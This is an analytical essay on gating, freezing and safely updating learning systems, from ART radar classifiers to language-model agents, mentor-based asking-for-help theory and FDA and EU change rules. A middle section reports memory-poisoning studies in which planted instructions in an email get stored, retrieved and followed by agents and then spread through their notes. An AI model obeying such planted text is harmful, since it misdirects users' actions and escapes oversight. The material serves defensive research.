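| USPS digits | Before selective training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average match score, ordinary images | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Average match score, manipulated images | 0.987 | 0.983 |
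| AUC for detecting manipulation | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Minimum separation between classes | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Number of categories | 6,058 | 11,434 |

After training, a gate that rejected low matches would have turned away ordinary images more readily than manipulated ones.

A one-feature example shows how this can happen. At a vigilance of 0.8, a category consists of the single point 0.20. An ordinary input at 0.20 has a match score of 1.00, and a manipulated input at 0.35 scores 0.85. The network misclassifies the manipulated input, learns the correct label, and stretches the category into a box from 0.20 to 0.35. Both inputs now score 0.85, because every input inside a box gets the same score. Another manipulated input then arrives at 0.50. Covering it would take a box 0.30 wide, which is too wide for a vigilance of 0.8, so the network creates a new category for it. This input scores 1.00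 from then on, higher than the ordinary input's 0.85.

Cairns and colleagues prove in general the first step, that the match between a category and an input stays exactly the same when the category absorbs the input under fast learning. They also prove that, after selective training, an input with a higher match score can be classified wrongly while one with a lower score is classified correctly, as happened in the USPS result.

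The minimum separation in the table is measured between the two categories of different classes that overlap most. It is 1 if they do not overlap and 0 if one completely covers the other. Learning from manipulated images reduced it by 78 percent, so categories of different classes overlapped more. The researchers tried to prevent this with a second gate, which checked the overlap before letting a category absorb a manipulated image. At strict settings, the gate blocked every absorption, so the network created a new category each time. At a looser setting, it allowed about 23 percent, and the classifier became much easier to fool. They found no setting that worked better than leaving out the second gate.

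Some training did help. Introducing mild manipulations first and strong ones later raised average accuracy under attack on USPS from 21.7 to 28.2 percent, and gave the best average on all four collections. Training on images prepared against an earlier snapshot of the model cut average accuracy under attack on MNIST, another collection of digits, from 61.5 to 14.8 percent. Yet on two of the collections, this same training looked like the best defence when the researchers tested it with attacks designed for a different model. A test result therefore applies to the version of the model tested, and may be a poor guide to the model once it has learned more.

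The same is true of a gate's threshold. An operator has to recalibrate it whenever the model it guards has learned, which would be constantly if the model learns from every input. It is more practical to update the model in batches and check the gate before each batch goes into use. That check needs examples the operator already knows to be ordinary or manipulated, because otherwise nobody would notice that the two kinds had swapped scores.

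Automatic recalibration would be more convenient, but it would also let an attacker manipulate the threshold. Kloft and Laskov kept their detector's radius fixed partly because a radius that adjusted to the data could be poisoned too. Some recent ART systems calculate their thresholds from their own input streams, which exposes them to this risk. An enemy could broadcast widely scattered pulses to make such a system more tolerant before sending the pulse that mattered.

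### Floods of new inputs

Every input that matches no existing category opens a new one, so an attacker can use up the system's memory by sending sufficiently varied signals, without targeting any particular category.

Ordinary noise already produces surplus categories. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe Gaussian ART, a variant developed partly to reduce this. It stores each category as a centre, a spread for each feature and a count of the inputs learned, so a stray reading only slightly changes a category that has learned many inputs. This helps when the surplus comes from scatter around real emitters, but less when someone deliberately spreads signals across the whole range. With many features, an attacker is unlikely to run out of new places to put them.

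Defensive training can have a similar effect. In Cairns and colleagues' experiments, it often roughly doubled the number of categories, to as many as 228,000 for a collection of handwritten letters. The extra categories used more memory and slowed evaluation, and they did not reliably improve protection. On MNIST, the harmful training created 103,000 categories, compared with 89,000 for the best method.

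Suppose the ship's library has room for 10,000 categories and a hostile transmitter sends 50 new kinds of pulse train a second. The library is full in 200 seconds. What happens next depends on how the operator handles low matches:

- If the system stops opening categories, it has no room for the next real emitter.
- If it deletes rarely used categories, it may lose the only record of a dangerous radar.
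- If it passes unfamiliar signals to the crew, they get 50 questions a second.
- If it freezes, the enemy has switched off its learning.

Kloft and Laskov mention but do not analyze an attack in which someone sends junk until the detector raises so many false alarms that the operator turns it off. The attack is also a problem for their own remedy, because a rule that halts learning when something looks wrong lets an attacker decide when learning halts.

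Limiting how many new categories can open per hour from one direction would slow a flood, but it would also delay the discovery of a real emitter on the same bearing. The operator could reserve part of the library for signals that a person has confirmed, so that a flood could fill only the provisional part.

### Corrupted memories in language-model agents

An AI agent that keeps written notes faces the same dangers in another form. It reads emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and some of what it reads ends up in its memory, where a planted instruction can affect later tasks as well as the current one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates a user's preferences about where to send invoices. An agent fooled by the email might misdirect one invoice, but if it stores the claim as a preference, it may misdirect every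 later one, long after the email has left its context.

They tested five open-source memory systems with the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In each run, they corrupted one result that the agent received during its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for 93 sequences of related tasks.

| Memory system | Stored the planted text (% of runs) | Retrieved it (% of later tasks) | Followed it (% of later tasks) |
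|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 |

Four of the systems almost always stored the planted text, so the large differences between systems arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, keeps the original text but usually returns only short facts extracted from it, and these often left out the instruction. When the researchers refined the wording of the planted text for each system, agents followed it more often with all five systems. With Letta, they followed it in 46.3 percent of later tasks.

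The text also spread, because an agent that followed the instruction could record what it had done, and the record then looked like evidence of an established practice. With the original wording, 18 to 40 percent of the tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved a later copy, either alone or beside the first entry. Deleting the first entry would therefore not have removed the problem.

A long, harmless history gave some protection. In one set of runs, the agent began with about 48 earlier conversations in memory, so the planted text competed with many more notes for retrieval. Agents followed it less often with every memory system. They never followed it with Letta, and they followed it most often with Memora, in 5.3 percent of later tasks. Even so, at least one later task went wrong in 45 percent of the Memora runs. Retrieval can let a poor new note displace a good old one, but here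 old notes displaced the planted text. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, too, a larger stock of clean data reduced the effect of each hostile input.

Checking records before they are stored catches only some manipulation. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks often stop records that are harmful in themselves, but miss fragments that look plausible individually and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together. They also miss records that stay dormant until an ordinary event triggers them. A match score has the same limitation because it compares one input with what is already stored, and can't account for how that input will combine with later ones.

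*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that six classes of attack on agents' memories succeeded about half the time on average, and existing defences against planted instructions did not prevent them. It also notes that agents retrieve long-term memories without checking where they came from. A record of each memory's origin would give a gate information that similarity cannot. The ship's library could likewise note which entries are based on a confirmed identification and which on an unknown transmitter's own pulses.

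#### Drift without an attacker

An agent's memory can also drift without an attack. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort a note. A user says they like mildly spicy food. The agent shortens this to "likes spicy food", later rewrites it as "loves very spicy food", and eventually recommends a dish made with one of the hottest peppers in the world. Each version is close to the one before, so a gate that compared each version only with the previous one would accept them all.

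Their proposed design, which they have not yet tested, keeps an unchangeable log of what the agent originally observed and regularly corrects the working memory against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites can reach Tε. With a correction every N rewrites, it stays near Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. At an error of 0.001 per rewrite, 1,000 rewrites could add up to 1.0, but correcting every 50 rewrites would limit the buildup between corrections to about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the corrections work. They might not if the log contains planted text, because the log would preserve that text too.

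The log gives the agent a reference that does not move with the data, as the fixed edge at 0.10 did for category 1, so many small changes add up to a visible one. The drawback is also similar. Lam and colleagues' design includes a gate that rejects any new note contradicting a protected fact, and they acknowledge that it could refuse a user's new address. They consider telling drift from a legitimate update an open problem. The ship's crew would face the same problem at 0.35, where the signal could equally come from an ageing radar or from an enemy imitating one.

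## What freezing protects and what it costs

A system that has stopped learning usually keeps acting. Freezing the classifier until the crew can tell an ageing radar from an imitation may therefore be less cautious than it seems. This casts doubt on the proposal's sixth premise, that freezing is the safe response whenever the gate fires.

### Weights, memories and actions

An operator can freeze an AI agent's model weights, its stored memories or its actions. Freezing its actions means making it abstain.

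| What the operator freezes | What this protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The way the model responds to a given prompt | New memories change the prompt, and old errors recur |
| Stored memories | The notes that the agent can retrieve | The agent acts on notes that are out of date |
| Actions | Whatever the agent could have damaged | Nobody does the task, and inaction may itself do harm |

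Shapira et al. (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents on a live chat server for two weeks. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers sent them ordinary requests or probed them for weaknesses, and found ten vulnerabilities. Freezing such an agent's memory after a suspicious message would keep the message out of its notes, but the agent could still act on it immediately by sending an email or deleting a file.

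### The agent that ran past the coin

A model that has stopped learning can act on old knowledge, as happened in a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training.

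The agent was not learning during the test, so no strange input could corrupt its weights. The frozen weights preserved both its skill at jumping and the wrong goal. A ship's classifier with frozen weights would likewise keep classifying the missile boat as a fishing boat.

Further learning can correct such a mistake. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards there. It went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. The two agents were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued learning.

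Another approach is to let the agent ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), the agent could ask an expert for its next move when it was unusually unsure of its own. For example, it might ask when its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80 percent of the situations it met in the original levels. This improved its results even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, where it had expected to find the coin, and seldom when it passed the coin itself. Asking late does no harm in CoinRun, but on the ship the agent could end up asking after the missile boat had fired.

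Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a later version of the experiment in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level. Several standard novelty detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. At 1 percent per step, the agent has a 39 percent chance of asking within 50 steps and a 95 percent chance within 300, so an agent stuck at the wall almost always gets help. Plaut points out that this works only because pursuing the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun.

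Novelty is also only one possible warning sign. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a run of unfamiliar observations with high uncertainty about the robot's next action. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to copy the output of a random network on observations from successful runs. The copy's errors are larger on observations unlike those. Combining the signs should reduce alarms over harmless novelty, but a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in a familiar-looking scene could trigger neither.

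### Old tests and old mistakes

The main reason to freeze a model's weights is to keep its pre-release test results valid. Engineers who change the model only in numbered versions can compare each version with the last and go back if something is wrong. Freezing also keeps copies identical, so a test of one ship's classifier applies to the whole fleet.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 support this caution. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it stored strategies from ordinary work. In Lim and colleagues' hardest image test, a network that never adapted did better than two that adapted continuously.

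In the same research, freezing did better than careless learning but worse than learning that a person or system checked. In that image test, learning with well-timed resets was far more accurate than not learning at all, and Xiong and colleagues' agents did better when they added verified successes to their memory than when it was fixed.

A frozen model also repeats its errors. If a hundred ships carry the same classifier and each meets the forty-first emitter ten times a day, the fleet makes the same mistake 1,000 times a day until it gets an update. Freezing did little harm in Granger and colleagues' short radar recordings, but over months or years a model's surroundings can move further from what it learned. Plaut cites several failures of models outside their training conditions, including pneumonia detectors that did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut also cites a 2025 finding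 that language models of all sizes do worse in a wide range of unfamiliar settings.

Updating one AI system can invalidate earlier tests of another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, gives a hypothetical hospital example. One system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how far the patient's vital signs may worsen before it alerts the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The second system has not changed, but its alerts may become less reliable because a "high-risk" rating no longer means what it did when engineers tested them. To keep the old test results valid, the hospital would have to freeze the connected systems as well. Otherwise, it would have to test them together after each update.

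### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

A model that has stopped learning still needs a way to act when its old knowledge may be wrong. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when such a model can rely on occasionally asking a mentor questions.

In their setting, an agent receives T inputs, one at a time. For each, it either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action carries some risk of catastrophe, which means any harm that nobody can repair. If μ_t is the chance that the action in round t avoids catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it throughout is

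μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it over 1,000 rounds.

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The agent never observes the risks, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

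It can apply an answer to similar inputs because of an assumption called local generalization. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L × distance between x and x′

If the constant L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the answer adds at most 1 percentage point of risk.

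#### Why occasional questions can fail

The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question falls to zero. This means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

To see why, imagine a million inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent can't use the safe action in one section to infer the safe action in any other. With L = 1, the risky action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

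If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent has to guess in them. About half of its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

If there were as many sections as inputs, the largest possible risk in each would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses far fewer sections than inputs, but more than the agent has questions.

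#### When questions can become rare

The example is so hard because the mentor's choices follow no pattern across sections. The second theorem assumes that the agent knows a set of possible policies, or rules for choosing actions, that includes the mentor's. Regret and the share of questions then both approach zero under either of two conditions:

- The set has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy for every combination of actions.
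- The set has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter requirement, which limits how many mistakes the agent can make even if an opponent chooses every input.

A threshold policy holds course if the frequency is below some cut-off and turns away if it is above. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because either action is possible at a single frequency, but no policy in the class turns away at a low frequency and holds course at a higher one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep choosing frequencies in whatever gap remains around the unknown cut-off.

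The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random, favouring those with higher weights. This policy proposes an action.
2. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It checks the proposed action against stored cases in which the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest of them is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

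Suppose the threshold is 0.05. The mentor has held course for an input at 0.30 and turned away for one at 0.41. A new input arrives at 0.40, and the agent proposes to hold course. The closest stored case is 0.01 away, but the mentor turned away in that case. The closest case that supports holding course is 0.10 away, so the agent asks.

The second step limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the third limits how bad each can be. Even a mistaken action is one the mentor chose for a nearby input, so it adds at most L × threshold to the risk. With an L of 1, a threshold of 0.001 and 20 mistakes, the total added risk is at most about 2 percent.

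#### Comparison with the vigilance test

Both tests compare a new input with stored experience, but they lead to different behaviour.

| | Vigilance test | Ask-for-help test |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the input with | The winning category's template | Inputs for which the mentor chose the proposed action |
| If the input is close enough | The category learns it | The agent acts and stores nothing |
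| If it is too far away | Another category or a new one learns it | The mentor decides, and the agent stores the answer |
| What sets the threshold | The user | The number of rounds and of features |

An agent using the ask-for-help test stores a new case only when an input is unfamiliar, which is almost the reverse of the proposed gate. This is safe because a trusted mentor supplies the answer.

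The test also alerts the mentor to slow drift. Suppose the threshold is 0.12 and the emitter rises from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05. If the mentor always approves the same action, the agent refers the pulse trains at 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 to the mentor and handles the other eleven itself. Inputs that pass the test don't become stored cases, so an enemy cannot move the boundary without the mentor seeing an example. A moving-centre gate accepted the same drift without alerting anyone.

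The theory assumes a mentor who answers immediately and always follows the same policy, which need not be the best one. Regret measures only how far the agent falls short of that policy, so a reckless mentor produces a reckless agent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. The ship's crew would also have to answer fast enough, and each question carries a penalty, as in the earlier calculation of when to absorb, create or ask.

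### Reward, and agents without a mentor

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may do little else of value. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that also seek reward and whose actions affect what they face later. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. Trial and error can't help, because by the time the agent learns which is which, it can no longer switch.

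They proved that an agent with a mentor can still approach the mentor's average reward while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question falls to zero. The comparison is strict because the mentor and the agent start from the same point and each follow their own path, so an early irreversible mistake counts against the agent in every later round. The proof assumes conditions similar to those in the first paper, including local generalization.

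The guarantee is weak when inputs have many features, because the mentor's answers then have to cover a much larger space. For n features, the familiarity threshold is

T^(−1/(n+1))

and the limit on the share of questions shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2))

The table shows both for a million rounds. The last column leaves out constants, so it shows how fast the limit falls, not the percentage of rounds in which an agent would ask.

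| Number of features | Familiarity threshold | Scaling of the limit on questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Granger and colleagues described each navigation-radar pulse with fifteen numbers. With that many numbers, even a hundred times as many rounds would lower the last figure only from 0.65 to 0.56. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, a requirement Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

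*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a related guarantee for an idealised agent that hands control to a mentor when it is too uncertain. The agent's own policy does not cause any given event with a simple description before a mentor has. A version that a real computer could run remains future work.

#### What an agent can learn alone

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. Its agent has a fixed policy that works well in familiar conditions, and for each input it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs have similar results. The agent sees the result only if it acts, so when it freezes by abstaining, it also stops learning what acting would do.

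Caution is provably necessary when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, because an agent that always acts in the first round can then have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is far from familiar conditions, the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. It must either risk disaster or give up whatever it could have gained.

Their algorithm therefore draws a boundary around the familiar conditions and always abstains outside it. It divides the inputs inside the boundary into small regions and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. Suppose the average result in a region is −3. If the margin of error is 4, the true value could still be positive, so the algorithm keeps acting. When further results reduce the margin to 2, it abstains in that region permanently.

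This is the closest of these models to the proposed gate, because the agent learns nothing from inputs that are too unfamiliar. But the guarantee depends on the agent also not acting on those inputs. It also assumes that doing nothing is always safe and that inputs keep coming from the same distribution. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a warship under attack can't protect itself by doing nothing. A drifting emitter violates the second assumption.

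#### Language models that quit

Current language models can apply a rough version of this rule if instructed to. Bonagiri and Plaut (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models as agents on 144 tasks that involved tools. In one version, the prompt told the agent to quit if, for instance, it could not rule out bad consequences for any action it might take next. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3.

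| Instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The detailed instruction helped more and had little downside. It may have worked partly by drawing attention to safety in general, since every version of the prompt that stressed safety also mentioned the option to quit. The tests also came from a single benchmark.

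Asking a useful question may be harder than quitting. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that leading coding agents solve complex tasks when given all the information but do very badly when the instructions are incomplete or ambiguous. It attributes the failures to poor judgement about when to ask for help.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators also have to decide when a product may change after somebody has tested it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows a manufacturer to include future changes to an AI-enabled device in the original application. The plan should contain:

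- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of a heart-rhythm classifier might plan to retrain it on recordings from more hospitals and release the new version only if it passes a specified test. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

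The FDA published the first final version of the guidance on December 4, 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current version dates from August 18, 2025. Another law firm, Knobbe Martens, notes that such guidance is not legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in medicine, hiring and education. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and must pass a new one after a "substantial modification". myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces the exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change in such a system or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* confirms that the exception can cover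 automatic adaptation.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A classifier that trained on its own confident labels would create this kind of feedback loop.

These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for many high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

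It is also unclear how much change the exception allows. In June 2026, EU officials were still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE describes a system that ranks job applicants and periodically retrains on the last twelve months of applications. The new data are the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. In another example, an employer lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Adjusting vigilance in an ART system would raise the same question.

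#### Rules for changes and rules for inputs

Both the FDA's plans and the EU's exception define the permitted changes before the product learns anything new. ART determines whether and where to learn each time an input arrives, using the categories it has by then. Nobody approves the particular change or tests the result before the system uses it on the next input.

A provider could try to describe ART's learning rule as a change determined in advance. For Fuzzy ART, it could specify the vigilance and the maximum size and number of categories. It could not list the categories that will form, because they depend on the inputs and their order. The EU exception also covers changes in performance, so the provider would probably have to show that accuracy stays within stated limits for any plausible sequence of inputs. ART's stability theorems don't establish this, since a stable category can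 still have the wrong label.

A vigilance test would fit more easily into such a plan if it only selected inputs for later training. Inputs with low match scores would go into a queue, people would label them, and engineers would train a new version and run the planned tests before releasing it. The weights would stay frozen between releases, which might be months apart. Until the next release, the old model would still have to answer, abstain or ask for each input that went into the queue.
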